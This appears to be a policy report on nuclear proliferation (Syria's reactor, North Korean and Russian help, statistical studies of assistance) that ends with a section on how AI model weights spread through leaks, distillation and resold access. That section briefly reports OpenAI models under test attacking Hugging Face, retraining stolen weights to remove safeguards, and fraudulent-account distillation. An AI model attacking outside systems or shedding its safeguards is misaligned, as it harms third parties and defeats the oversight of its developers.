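The biggest discovery was in a hidden store called Site 99. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Israel had watched it for about two years and had bombed its entrances soon after Assad fell. Syria's new officials said they had not known that it held nuclear material. They notified the IAEA of a previously undeclared site on 17 July 2026, and inspectors had to "tear down walls" to reach the material, according to Liechtenstein (2026), in *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*. An American official had told Axios that the store held yellowcake, a powder made from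 uranium ore, but the inspectors found about 73 tonnes of uranium metal, most of it already in fuel rods.

These discoveries answered some of the questions left open in 2008:

| Question | American view in April 2008 | IAEA findings by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Was it a reactor? | Yes, with high confidence | Yes, and almost complete |
| Did North Korea help build it? | Yes, with medium confidence at the time of the strike and more afterwards | No new finding |
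| Where would the fuel come from? | No public answer | A plant in Syria; 55 tonnes of uranium in fuel rods |
| Where would Syria separate the plutonium? | No reprocessing plant near al-Kibar | One related site linked to "planned reprocessing activities" |
| Was it for weapons? | Yes, but with low confidence | A design "very efficient" for producing weapons material; no judgment on intent |

The American officials had little confidence that the reactor was meant for weapons because they had not found the other parts of a weapons program. The fuel and the reprocessing plans make a weapons purpose much more likely. They also make the photograph of Chon more significant, because he was an expert in the kind of fuel Syria was making. However, nobody has shown that he taught the Syrians how to make it.

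The IAEA may not look much further into the North Korean connection. Its head, Rafael Grossi, said he had no mandate to do so (Zappei and Colborne, *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete*, 2026). On 9 September its board voted unanimously to end the investigation (Asharq Al-Awsat, *UN Nuclear Watchdog Board Wraps up Probe into Syria's Past*, 2026).

### Why the reactor does not count

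Kroenig's definition of sensitive assistance excludes al-Kibar, as it does every reactor, because Syria would still have had to reprocess the fuel. Yet al-Kibar had no power lines, was less suitable for research than Syria's existing facilities, and would have run on natural uranium, which requires no enrichment plant.

A definition based on purpose would include al-Kibar but would be hard to apply. American analysts had photographs of the inside of the reactor and still had low confidence in their judgment about its purpose. Classifying transfers by technology avoids such arguments but can miss a supplier that knows what its customer wants. If North Korea also helped with the planned reprocessing, the case would meet Kroenig's definition, but no public evidence shows who was to provide it.

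The deal broadly fits Kroenig's theory. North Korea could not have invaded Syria, had no protector strong enough to restrain it, and shared Syria's hostility to the United States. But when reporters asked about North Korea's motive, the American officials answered "cash". They had considered whether North Korea was building the reactor abroad for its own use and concluded that it was probably for Syria. They would not say how much Syria paid.

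### The small price North Korea paid

Syria lost the reactor and spent more than a decade under investigation. North Korea suffered no comparable penalty, although a UN resolution had banned it from exporting nuclear technology in October 2006 and American officials said its nuclear staff were near the reactor in 2007.

The United States kept its evidence secret for nearly eight months, partly because it feared that publicity would push Syria to retaliate against Israel, risking war. The secrecy also kept the evidence from the IAEA, whose director, Mohamed ElBaradei, criticized both the delay and the bombing.

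Washington was also negotiating for an account of North Korea's own nuclear work and was close to a deal to remove the country from the US list of state sponsors of terrorism. A State Department official complained that the briefings had made "a difficult job impossible", according to ABC News' *White House to Detail N. Korean-Syrian Nuke Connection*. Even so, the United States removed North Korea from the list that October. Crail describes a tentative understanding under which North Korea would not have to confess, only refrain from denying the American account.

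North Korea was also difficult to punish further. It was already under sanctions, and attacking it was far more dangerous than attacking Syria because it had tested a nuclear weapon. Pakistan had also avoided serious punishment over Khan, because the United States needed its help elsewhere. Other suppliers could reasonably conclude that the buyer bears most of the risk.

### Russia and the North Korean submarine

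North Korea may now be receiving nuclear help itself. On 4 December 2026 a South Korean lawmaker disclosed a military intelligence assessment that the visible exterior of North Korea's first nuclear-powered submarine was in the final stage of construction. AsiaOne's *North Korea's first nuclear-powered submarine in final construction stage, Seoul says* (2026) reports that such a submarine could make the country's nuclear forces harder to detect. The Korea Times' *N. Korea appears to be nearing exterior completion of nuclear-powered sub* (2026) reports that the assessment gave no details of a reactor.

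South Korea and the United States are investigating whether Russia helped North Korea build its first nuclear submarine. Зеркало.az's *Путин мог помочь Ким Чен Ыну построить первую ядерную подлодку* (2026), a Russian-language summary of a Reuters report, says there is no direct evidence of a transfer and that the Kremlin has denied one. Newdick (2026), in *North Korea's First Nuclear Submarine In Final Stage Of Construction*, thinks North Korea probably needed outside help but does not establish whose. A finished hull is weak evidence either way, because the reactor is harder to build and outsiders have not seen it.

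Russia has an obvious reason to help North Korea, which has sent troops to fight in Russia's war against Ukraine. *Experts worry about nuclear quid pro quo in Russia-North Korea alliance* (Höller, 2026) reports that analysts disagree about whether Russia would provide submarine technology in return. Kroenig's theory would normally predict a refusal, because Russia borders North Korea and could send troops there. But North Korea has had the bomb for twenty years, so Russia has already lost most of the freedom of action that Kroenig would expect it to protect. Helping would still reduce Russia's leverage, because North Korea needs Russia less with every skill it acquires, as the Soviet Union discovered with China.

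Kroenig's definition would not cover this transfer either, because North Korea already has nuclear weapons and a submarine's power plant is a reactor.

### Pakistan, the United States and Saudi Arabia

On 17 September 2025 Pakistan and Saudi Arabia signed a pact that treats an attack on one as an attack on both. Within days Pakistan's defense minister, Khawaja Asif, said Pakistan's capabilities would be available to Saudi Arabia under the pact, and that nuclear weapons were "not on the radar". In August 2026 the two countries and Türkiye set up a mutual defense pact, the Makkah Defense Agreement.

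None of this amounts to a documented nuclear transfer. Pakistan could promise to defend Saudi Arabia with its own weapons without giving it any technology. That would let Pakistan keep more influence over its ally and avoid a quarrel with Washington. The incentives for a transfer are Saudi money and the kingdom's growing security fears, since Yemen's Houthi movement was attacking it in autumn 2026. The two countries mostly lack the common enemy in Kroenig's theory, because Pakistan's main rival is India and Saudi Arabia's is Iran.

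The United States is the other possible source. In November 2025 the American and Saudi governments said they had completed negotiations on civil nuclear cooperation. In its summary, the White House promised strong nonproliferation standards but did not mention enrichment, the most disputed issue in years of talks. If American companies helped build an enrichment plant, their help would count as sensitive assistance under Kroenig's definition, even with IAEA inspectors on site.

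His theory predicts that the United States is the country least likely to agree to this. Gheorghe's warning that Saudi Arabia could turn to China better explains why the United States is tempted. The danger of a Saudi bomb is more than hypothetical, since Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that Saudi Arabia would follow "as soon as possible" if Iran developed a bomb.

### Talk of help for Iran

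On 22 June 2025, hours after the American strikes on Iran, the former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev wrote that several countries were ready to supply Iran with nuclear warheads. He did not name them, and the next day he said that Russia had no intention of supplying any. A Russian gift of warheads would have no precedent in the record since 1945 and would break Russia's obligations under the NPT. It would also give nuclear weapons to a neighbor whose interests often differ from Russia's.

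North Korea would have fewer reservations about helping Iran. It shares an enemy with Iran, needs money and has sold Iran missiles for decades. In 2008 American intelligence officials said they knew of no nuclear connection between the two. RUSI argues that North Korea could become a supplier on Khan's scale if its leaders used the networks that buy parts for its weapons to export instead. Its leaders would probably make that decision themselves, because a rogue trader would have little room to operate there. They would have to expect close American and Israeli surveillance of anything they sent to Iran.

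IAEA inspectors are poorly placed to notice such help. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*, reports that by September 2026 they had not returned to the Iranian sites bombed in June 2025. Because Iran's enriched uranium is unaccounted for, the agency would struggle to tell a new foreign supply from material Iran already had.

### Would anyone notice a new network?

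*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) treats detection as a technological race. 3D printing and AI models that could replace some tacit knowledge make a secret program easier to build or hide, while better satellites and software that searches trade records for suspicious purchases make it easier to expose. Commercial demand steadily advances the first group of technologies, but governments tend to improve the second in jumps, often after a crisis such as the exposure of Khan's network.

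The model gives each side a score. *P* is the proliferator's ability to evade detection, *D* is the world's ability to detect, and the gap between them is

*RAI* = *P* − *D*

where *RAI* stands for Relative Advantage Index. *P* starts at 20 and *D* at 50, so detectors begin 30 points ahead. With ordinary improvements in detection, the chance of discovering a secret program is

0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + *e*^(0.4 × *RAI*))

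In Allison and Herzog's model, the chance of detecting a secret weapons effort is almost 100% at the start, 55% when detection and evasion are evenly matched, and never below 10%, because some secrets always leak. They assume that states begin one such effort every twenty years. They compare three speeds of AI progress, with either ordinary improvements in detection or a large early investment in it. In a second version of the model, more states try once evasion looks easy.

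| Doubling time of evasion technology | Ordinary detection | Large early investment | Ordinary detection, more states try | Large early investment, more states try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| 25 months | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 7 months | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

The numbers are the expected number of undetected attempts over ten years. The assumed rate is 0.5 attempts per decade, so 0.40 means that about four in five would go undetected. Better detection helps a great deal when evasion improves slowly but very little when it improves fast. In the fastest case, Allison and Herzog favor controls on the enabling technology, including AI model weights, and efforts to reduce the demand for nuclear weapons.

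Allison and Herzog present the model as a way to structure the problem, not as a forecast, and most of its numbers are assumptions. Some of the reported results are hard to reconcile with the formulas. For example, Allison and Herzog write that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% halves the risk in the fastest case, but the formula above implies a fall of about 6%. Montgomery doubts the premise, arguing that states may struggle to absorb new technologies into a nuclear program. Allison and Herzog reply that general-purpose AI is already so widespread that many states will have people who can use it.

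To check their assumed rate of attempts, they count four secret programs uncovered since 1991, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. Counting discoveries can't show how many programs went undetected. They also count Syria as a success for detection, although the United States took about six years to identify the reactor and the fuel stayed out of inspectors' reach for almost two decades. In the model, a program is either detected or not, but in Syria a few months' delay could have meant bombing a running reactor full of radioactive fuel.

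The model also covers secret programs in general, not trade between a supplier and a buyer. Trade gives intelligence agencies more to find because it involves travel, shipments and payments. Libya's order from Khan gave them many chances to detect it. A sale by North Korea could involve far fewer outsiders, as the Syrian reactor did. Israel got its best evidence of that project from one official's computer.

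## Whether outside help makes a bomb more likely

Governments try to detect and stop nuclear transfers because they expect foreign help to create more nuclear states. China and Pakistan built bombs after receiving help, but Libya got almost nothing from its purchases, and Montgomery argues that help can even delay a program. No one can tell from a single case what the country would have done without help. Political scientists have therefore compared recipients with countries that received none, first for sensitive assistance and then for ordinary civil aid, and they disagree about the effects of both.

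### Kroenig's estimate

In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig gives four reasons to expect sensitive assistance to help a state build a bomb. A supplier can provide a proven design, which lets the recipient's engineers skip a stage of the work. Its experts can pass on tacit knowledge and reduce trial and error. Importing technology may cost less than developing it at home. Help can also advance a program so quickly that its opponents have little time to stop it.

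The test covers 156 countries between 1945 and 2000. It has 5,901 observations, each for one country in one year. For each of these country-years, Kroenig recorded whether the country had ever received sensitive assistance and whether it acquired nuclear weapons. He then used a Cox proportional-hazards model, a method common in medical research for estimating how a treatment changes patients' risk of dying. Here the hazard is the chance that a country without nuclear weapons acquires them in a given year:

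*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × *e*^(*b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …)

The baseline hazard, *h*₀(*t*), is the same for all countries. Each *x* is a characteristic of the country, and each *b* is the estimated weight of that characteristic. For sensitive assistance, *x* is 1 if the country has received any and 0 if it has not, so assistance multiplies the hazard by *e*^*b*. Kroenig's main estimate of *b* is 2.093, which makes a recipient's hazard about 8.1 times that of a similar country without help. This is the 711% increase he reports.

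The other characteristics in the model include income per person, trade, democracy, long-running rivalries and alliances with nuclear powers. The model also includes a simple measure of industry, based on whether the country makes its own steel and can generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity.

Kroenig also made two narrower comparisons. One covers only the 18 countries that had a nuclear weapons program. The other uses matching, which compares each country-year with assistance to the most similar one without it and discards the rest.

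| Comparison | Countries | Country-years | Help multiplies the risk by | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All countries, no other characteristics | 156 | 5,901 | 28 | 4–179 |
| All countries, with other characteristics | 156 | 5,901 | 8.1 | 2.3–28 |
| Countries with a weapons program | 18 | 398 | 4.4 | 1.1–17 |
| Matched country-years | 48 | 280 | 12.8 | 1.7–96 |

The ranges come from Kroenig's published standard errors. The third row is the 338% increase he reports for states already trying to build a bomb. For the matched sample, he reports an increase of more than 1,200%, slightly more than his published coefficient implies.

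All four estimates are statistically significant but very imprecise. Among states already trying to build a bomb, help might have raised the risk by only an eighth or multiplied it by 17.

Industry had an even larger estimated effect than outside help, with countries above the industrial threshold facing about 31 times the risk of those below it. Kroenig found only modest support for explanations based on what states want, such as protection from a rival. He concluded that scholars should spend less effort studying which states want nuclear weapons and more studying which can produce them.

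### Nine successes

A large percentage increase in a tiny risk can still leave the risk small. Countries acquired the bomb at most nine times in 5,901 country-years, a rate of no more than about 0.15% a year. If a country had a 0.1% chance of getting the bomb in a given year, help would raise it to about 0.8%. Nine of the twelve countries Kroenig counts as recipients still had no bomb in 2000.

The small number of successes also limits what any statistical method can establish. Kroenig's result held when he removed any one of the three countries that got the bomb with outside help (China, Israel and Pakistan), but removing any two made it statistically insignificant. He considers this unsurprising, since only one such country would remain. Still, an estimate for the whole world then depends on three countries, each of which had a powerful enemy and badly wanted the bomb.

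The count of six unaided successes should also be interpreted carefully, because three of them, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, had the bomb before 1958, when the first transfer on Kroenig's list took place. Of the six countries that acquired it later in the period, three had received help. A study that ran past 2000 would count North Korea as a fourth aided success, although it built its first bomb without Khan's help.

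### The replication

Kroenig's measure of industry only separates countries above a threshold from those below it, so a country as large as China scores the same as a medium-sized industrial one. *Nuclear Assistance Does Not Cause Nuclear Proliferation* (Bowen, Tariq and Weisfeiler, 2010) added a broader measure, the composite index of national capability. The index averages a country's share of the world's population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending. With the index included, sensitive assistance had little effect on the probability of acquiring nuclear weapons.

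One explanation is that strong countries are more likely both to receive help and to build bombs, and that Kroenig mistook the effect of their strength for the effect of the help. That is plausible for China, which had a vast population and army, but much less so for Israel, a small country that scores low on any index based on shares of world totals. The index is also a rough guide to nuclear ability, since having more soldiers or city dwellers does not make it easier to enrich uranium.

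Kroenig had also added sensitive assistance to two earlier statistical models of proliferation by other scholars, and it was significant in every version. With so few successes, however, one extra variable that overlaps with the others can erase a result whether or not the effect is real. The replication is good evidence that Kroenig's percentages are fragile, but weaker evidence for the claim in its title, because failing to detect an effect in nine cases does not prove that there is none.

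### Does civil aid have the same effect?

Kroenig's definition excludes reactors and training, which account for most nuclear aid. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) examined the effects of this wider trade using a large set of civil nuclear agreements. Countries that received civil aid were more likely to start a weapons program and to complete a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. Research reactors, power reactors and the training of scientists all raised the risk. Fuhrmann used India and Pakistan as examples and concluded that no nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof".

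Civil nuclear aid can make a bomb more likely even if the government receiving it does not want one when it signs the agreement. The aid leaves the country with trained people and equipment, which make a later weapons program cheaper. If a crisis then gives the government a reason to want nuclear weapons, it has less work left to do.

In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found a similar pattern in aid from the IAEA itself. Countries that received the agency's technical aid on the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons.

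Kroenig, by contrast, found that countries that had ever had foreign help in building a research or power reactor were less likely to get the bomb, although the difference was statistically significant only in some versions of his model. He suggests that the bargain in the NPT may be working, with governments giving up the chance of a weapon in exchange for civil technology. The two studies measured slightly different things. Kroenig recorded only whether a country had received reactor help and whether it got the bomb, while Fuhrmann covered many kinds of agreement and also the decision to start a weapons program.

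### Miller on nuclear energy programs

Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) covers only countries with a power reactor in operation or under construction. This excludes more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data that signed agreements on nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. Miller lists 28 countries that had energy programs but did not pursue nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2009. Some of them, such as Finland, Japan and Ukraine, faced serious military threats.

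The annual chance of starting a weapons program between 1954 and 2000 depends on which reactors count:

| Definition of an energy program | Countries with one | Countries without one |
|---|---|---|
| A power reactor in operation | 0.17% | 0.25% |
| A power reactor in operation or under construction | 0.51% | 0.20% |

These percentages are based on very few events. The first is one weapons program in 592 country-years and the larger one below it is four in 780, so a difference of three programs is enough to change which risk is higher.

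Miller then controlled for income and industry, since richer countries are both more likely to have reactors and better able to build bombs. On the broader definition, an energy program raised the odds of starting a weapons program by 40%, which was too little to distinguish from chance. Basic industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. The link between energy and weapons programs was not significant in any of his nine main models, and in seven, energy programs were associated with fewer weapons programs.

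Countries that were already pursuing weapons succeeded at similar rates with and without a nuclear energy program. Four of the nine with a program succeeded, as did three of the eight without one. North Korea is hard to classify because a foreign consortium briefly worked on power reactors there but never finished them. Counting it as having a program changes the success rates to 50% with one and about 29% without.

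The date a researcher assigns to the start of a weapons program can matter as much. Miller finds that only Argentina had a working power reactor before it began to pursue weapons. He excludes Pakistan because he dates its weapons program to January 1972, eleven months before its first power reactor started up. Had he dated the program to the months after India's 1974 test, Pakistan would have counted too.

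Miller does not deny that energy programs make a bomb technically easier. He argues that two political effects offset this advantage:

- **Detection:** An energy program involves foreign contracts, large visible sites and usually inspections, so other governments are more likely to notice a weapons program alongside it.
- **Dependence:** Most countries with reactors rely on foreign companies for fuel and parts. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had working power reactors, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type. A government that pursued the bomb could lose its fuel supply.

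He concedes that his tests have limited statistical power because energy programs and weapons programs are both rare. His results are better evidence against a very strong link than against a modest one.

Fuhrmann and Miller may both be partly right, because the effect of a reactor depends heavily on the conditions of its sale, and an average over fifty years hides this. India received its Canadian reactor without safeguards, but a country that imports a power reactor today usually has to accept inspections at all its nuclear sites. Gibbons accepts that studies linking aid to proliferation may help explain some cases, but thinks they have drawn attention away from this use of nuclear supply to discourage weapons programs.

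### States that want bombs seek help

A government that wants a bomb is more likely to ask for nuclear help and also more likely to build a bomb. Because of this selection effect, countries that receive help could build bombs more often than others even if the help were useless.

The effect can be large. Suppose that ten of 100 countries are determined to build a bomb, and each has a 40% chance of success with or without help. The other 90 are not trying. Suppliers help five of the determined countries and five of the rest. On average, two of the ten recipients (20%) and two of the 90 countries without help (about 2%) get the bomb. Recipients appear nine times as likely to succeed, although the help made no difference.

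Suppliers are selective too. Kroenig's own theory of supply predicts that states help countries that share their enemies, and a shared enemy also gives the recipient a reason to want nuclear weapons. India's hostility helps explain both why China aided Pakistan and why Pakistan was so determined to build a bomb.

In Kroenig's data, the countries that received assistance were very different from those that did not. About 76% of the country-years with assistance involved a long-running rivalry, compared with 27% of those without. For industrial capacity, the figures were 75% and 23%. Matching narrowed these gaps to 77% against 74% for rivalry and 75% against 73% for industrial capacity.

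But matching can balance only the factors a researcher has measured. The data show whether a country had a rival, but not how much it feared that rival or whether its leaders had secretly decided to build a bomb. Kroenig presents the matched estimate as an additional check because methodologists disagree about how to apply matching to data collected over time.

The comparison among the 18 countries with weapons programs is more useful because it leaves out countries that were not trying to build a bomb. In this group, help multiplies the risk by 4.4 instead of 8.1, which suggests that part of the main result reflects a desire for the bomb. But even these countries did not all try equally hard. Pakistan kept going under sanctions, while South Korea gave up when its suppliers and its protector pressured it.

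Selection can also make outside help look less useful than it is, because weak programs are often the most eager buyers. The United States worked hardest to block the sales that looked most likely to lead to a weapon, so some of the transfers that might have mattered most never happened. Nobody knows which of these biases is larger.

More elaborate statistics cannot easily solve the problem. Miller notes that researchers have reported more than thirty apparently significant predictors of nuclear proliferation, though far fewer countries have built the bomb. Studies of the NPT face the same problem. Kroenig found that the treaty's members were less likely to acquire nuclear weapons, but governments that do not want the bomb are also more willing to join. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* raises the possibility that the treaty's effect is fundamentally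 impossible to identify this way.

### Countries that built centrifuges alone

Kemp (2014) concludes in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that almost any state could now build a basic centrifuge of 1960s design without foreign assistance or export-controlled materials. He reviewed the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries, along with once-secret American and British government studies. According to MIT News' *3 Questions*, he also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran.

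Fourteen countries acquired centrifuges with "a minimum of technical and human resources", according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), a report on Kemp's article. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, writes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that 13 of the 20 states that built enrichment facilities had no outside help. The two counts could both be right, because a country can receive some help and still manage with modest resources.

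Countries working "without outside help" had no government or trader that had agreed to supply them, but they could still build on other people's research. Jenkins notes that the necessary information has long been public. They also benefited from ordinary industrial progress. In the 1950s the work required the most advanced manufacturing tools of the time, but Kemp thinks the technical barrier gradually disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s.

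This change over time is a problem for Kroenig's estimate because, in his model, help multiplies a country's risk by the same factor in every year from 1945 to 2000. If Kemp is right, help should have mattered less as the technology became easier. China, Israel and Pakistan had all begun receiving sensitive assistance by 1974, when the barrier was still relatively high.

Kemp's survey has a selection problem of its own. Countries that start centrifuge programs tend to have engineers and some industry already, so their success is weaker evidence of what countries that never tried could do. A country with a working centrifuge still has to build and run a plant, produce enough highly enriched uranium and make a weapon. Kemp's survey is therefore better evidence that a state can develop a centrifuge alone than that it can build a bomb alone.

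Most of the countries that could have gone on to build nuclear weapons chose not to. Italy and Sweden, for example, developed centrifuges but never built any weapons. Kemp told MIT News that such states seem satisfied with having the option, and that they value good relations with the United States and other countries more than a bomb. This weakens Kroenig's advice to focus on which states can produce nuclear weapons. If many states have the ability and few use it, differences in what they want must explain much of why some build weapons and others don't.

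Hymans's *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* reports that the early nuclear weapons projects all succeeded, while later ones took longer and failed more often. This record also contradicts a purely technical explanation. If technology were the main obstacle, later projects should have been quicker and more successful than early ones.

Kemp and Hymans agree more than this contrast suggests. Kemp told MIT News that the remaining difficulty is knowing how to run a research and development program, and said that Libya and possibly Iraq were held back by their own institutions.

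Kemp would keep export controls because they can make a badly run program's difficulties worse and still restrict more advanced centrifuges and other routes to a bomb. Jenkins adds that controls slow a state by forcing it to develop the technology and solve each fault itself. Both would put more effort into changing the reasons governments want nuclear weapons.

### Success, speed and visibility

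Kroenig's model does not separate help that lets a country get the bomb at all from help that only lets it get the bomb sooner, because both raise the estimated hazard. For example, a determined state with a 5% chance of success each year would eventually succeed without help, after an average of 20 years. If help multiplied that yearly chance by 4.4, the average wait would fall to less than five years.

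Israel is the strongest evidence that outside help can decide whether a country gets a bomb. According to Kroenig, its nuclear program in 1958 was little more than an atomic energy commission and a small research reactor. Israel might have found another way to build a bomb without French help, but no other supplier was offering the same package.

China and Pakistan both had large programs of their own, so the more likely benefit of outside help was speed. But help did not guarantee a quick result. By Kroenig's dates, China had a bomb six years after it first received sensitive assistance, Israel after eight and Pakistan after sixteen. Help seems to speed up a competent, determined program more reliably than it rescues a poor one.

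Outside help can make a nuclear program more or less visible, depending on how the help arrives. Kroenig expects assistance to shield a program from foreign pressure, as French secrecy did for Israel. Miller expects nuclear energy programs to expose a country to more pressure, and Khan's customers also became easier to track.

*Scientific intelligence, nuclear assistance, and bargaining* presents a mathematical model in which technical aid shortens the time to a bomb but also shows the supplier how competent the recipient's scientists are. This helps the supplier judge what else to offer the recipient to keep it from building one. In some versions of the model, this information is worth the leverage the supplier gives up. Governments that oppose proliferation might therefore still provide nuclear aid, although the model does not show that any have done so for this reason.

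Programs with little outside help can be the hardest to detect. Miller, citing Kemp, writes that most countries that developed centrifuges on their own did so undetected. In 1983 the CIA found "no identifiable nuclear weapon program" in Iraq and judged that a weapons capability by the 1990s would depend critically on a foreign supplier providing a large reactor. Iraq had turned to secret uranium enrichment instead.

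## How AI models spread beyond the companies that made them

A country that bought centrifuge drawings still had to learn to build the machines, and Iran took about twenty years to run a large plant. A thief who copies an AI model's weights gets something much closer to a finished product. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training. Together with the model's architecture, which sets how the numbers fit together, they are the entire working model, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

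As of December 2026, no theft of a frontier model's weights is publicly known. AI capabilities have still spread through leaks, distillation, resold access and open releases, and these routes give the recipient very different things.

### What stolen weights give a thief

Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, skilled researchers and carefully chosen data. A thief skips the training and needs only enough chips to run the result. The memory required is roughly

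memory = number of weights × bytes per weight

A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Thirteen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each could hold it, and the calculations would require a few more. The leading companies do not publish the size of their models, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that many companies and almost any government could run a single copy.

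A thief would find it much harder to use the model as widely as its developer does. One copy can handle many requests at once, but serving millions of users, or running thousands of AI agents that work together, requires a data center and the electricity to run it.

A thief also needs engineers to get the model running on the available chips, connect it to other software and fix what breaks. The weights do not include the training data or the methods that produced them, so improving the model takes much more skill than running it. If the thief cannot improve the model, it will become outdated as its developer releases better versions.

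Unlike a centrifuge, a stolen AI model may supply some of the expertise that a thief lacks, such as how to diagnose faults in running it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Alibaba used Anthropic's Claude models to help develop its infrastructure for building AI and to research model designs. Alibaba already had experienced engineers, so the case does not show how much a model could help a thief who had none.

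A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse dangerous requests, look for misuse and ban users. It can't do any of this with a stolen copy of the weights, and whoever has that copy can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 3* notes that researchers have bypassed the restrictions on Meta's LLaMA models.

### The LLaMA leak

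The best-known leak of model weights happened in 2023. That February, Meta announced a language model called LLaMA and let researchers apply for the weights. Within a week, users had posted them on several websites, in breach of Meta's terms. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, considers this kind of spread irreversible, because people can copy the files, store them offline and pass them on in ways that can't be traced.

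In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University trained LLaMA further on text generated by an OpenAI model, for less than $600. They took the resulting model, Alpaca, offline over safety concerns but left the instructions for recreating it online. Alpaca combined one company's weights with the outputs of another company's model, and others could repeat the work without taking anything more from either company.

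The LLaMA leak was an onward transfer rather than a break-in. Meta had given the weights to outsiders on condition that they not share them, and a recipient evidently passed them on. The leak is weak evidence of how much harm a similar one would do today, because LLaMA was far less capable than the models of 2026 and Meta later released its successors for anyone to download.

Some incidents in 2026 were not thefts, although they sounded like them. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how OpenAI models under test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. The models were acting on outside systems, and nobody has reported that anyone else obtained their weights, though headlines called the incident an escape.

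A theft may have happened even though no case is public. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a company may not notice, and a company that does has commercial reasons to keep quiet. Iran's first centrifuge purchase stayed out of public view for about fifteen years, even though it involved physical goods and foreign sellers.

### Distillation by Chinese developers

In distillation, a developer sends a strong "teacher" model many questions and trains a "student" model on the answers. The developer does not need the teacher's weights. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. American companies object when competitors secretly distill American models, usually through false accounts.

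OpenAI has raised the issue of distillation since early 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). By September, Anthropic had linked seven Chinese developers to further campaigns and published counts for five of them.

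| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May–July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May–July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The daily averages are the totals divided by the number of days, counting May to July as 92 days. DeepSeek's campaign looks much larger relative to Moonshot's by daily average than by total, though two busy weeks may not be typical.

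In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI backed the accusations. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six Chinese firms and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy. The agencies call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the value of the data DeepSeek took. They also judge that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. But it could have known about them without ordering them, and the same distinction makes it hard to assign responsibility for Khan's sales.

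Some details in the agencies' account are unreliable. They date DeepSeek's distillation for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later in 2025, among the models it used. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so it could have used those two only for later versions. The agencies also report that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models. Anthropic, however, mentions only one distillation case involving models of that class, and says Zhipu gave up on Fable because of its safeguards.

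China rejects the accusations. Its commerce ministry called them baseless in fact and law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain its models. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026), Chen and Zhang quote Tian Feng, a former dean of the Intelligence Industry Research Institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who told the state-owned Global Times that the Americans were trying to "kick away the ladder". Tian added that the whole industry uses distillation.

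That is true of the technique but does not address the accusation of fraud. Anthropic can see who uses its accounts better than any outsider, but it also competes with the companies it accuses and wants the US government to penalize them. The evidence that Chinese developers collected Claude's answers on a large scale is therefore stronger than the evidence of how much those answers improved their models.

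A distilled model picks up the abilities that its teacher's answers reveal, rather than copying the teacher outright. Its developer still has to supply the chips, the engineers and usually a capable model to start from. Anthropic's own experiments suggest that the gains can still spread widely across subjects. A student can become more useful for biological or cyber work even when few of the exchanges concern those subjects. The teacher's safeguards do not carry over to the student.

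Restricting access seems to help. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distill Mythos 5 or its predecessor, Mythos Preview, neither of which was open to the general public. But a company that closes its best models to most customers gives up most of the income from them.

The campaigns exposed data from the Chinese developers' customers. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek and Moonshot secretly forwarded some of their users' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own models' output. Through these requests, Anthropic saw surveillance footage from a user it believed was linked to the Chinese military, and working passwords for a Russian government database. Intelligence agencies similarly learned about the nuclear programs of Khan's customers by watching their supplier.

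### The market in resold access

Many people in China use American models without distilling them. Anthropic and other companies do not offer their models there, so a gray market resells access. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes this market, drawing on a study by Zilan Qian for the newsletter ChinaTalk. The customers include students, professors, programmers and hobbyists, and some pay 70–90% less than the official price.

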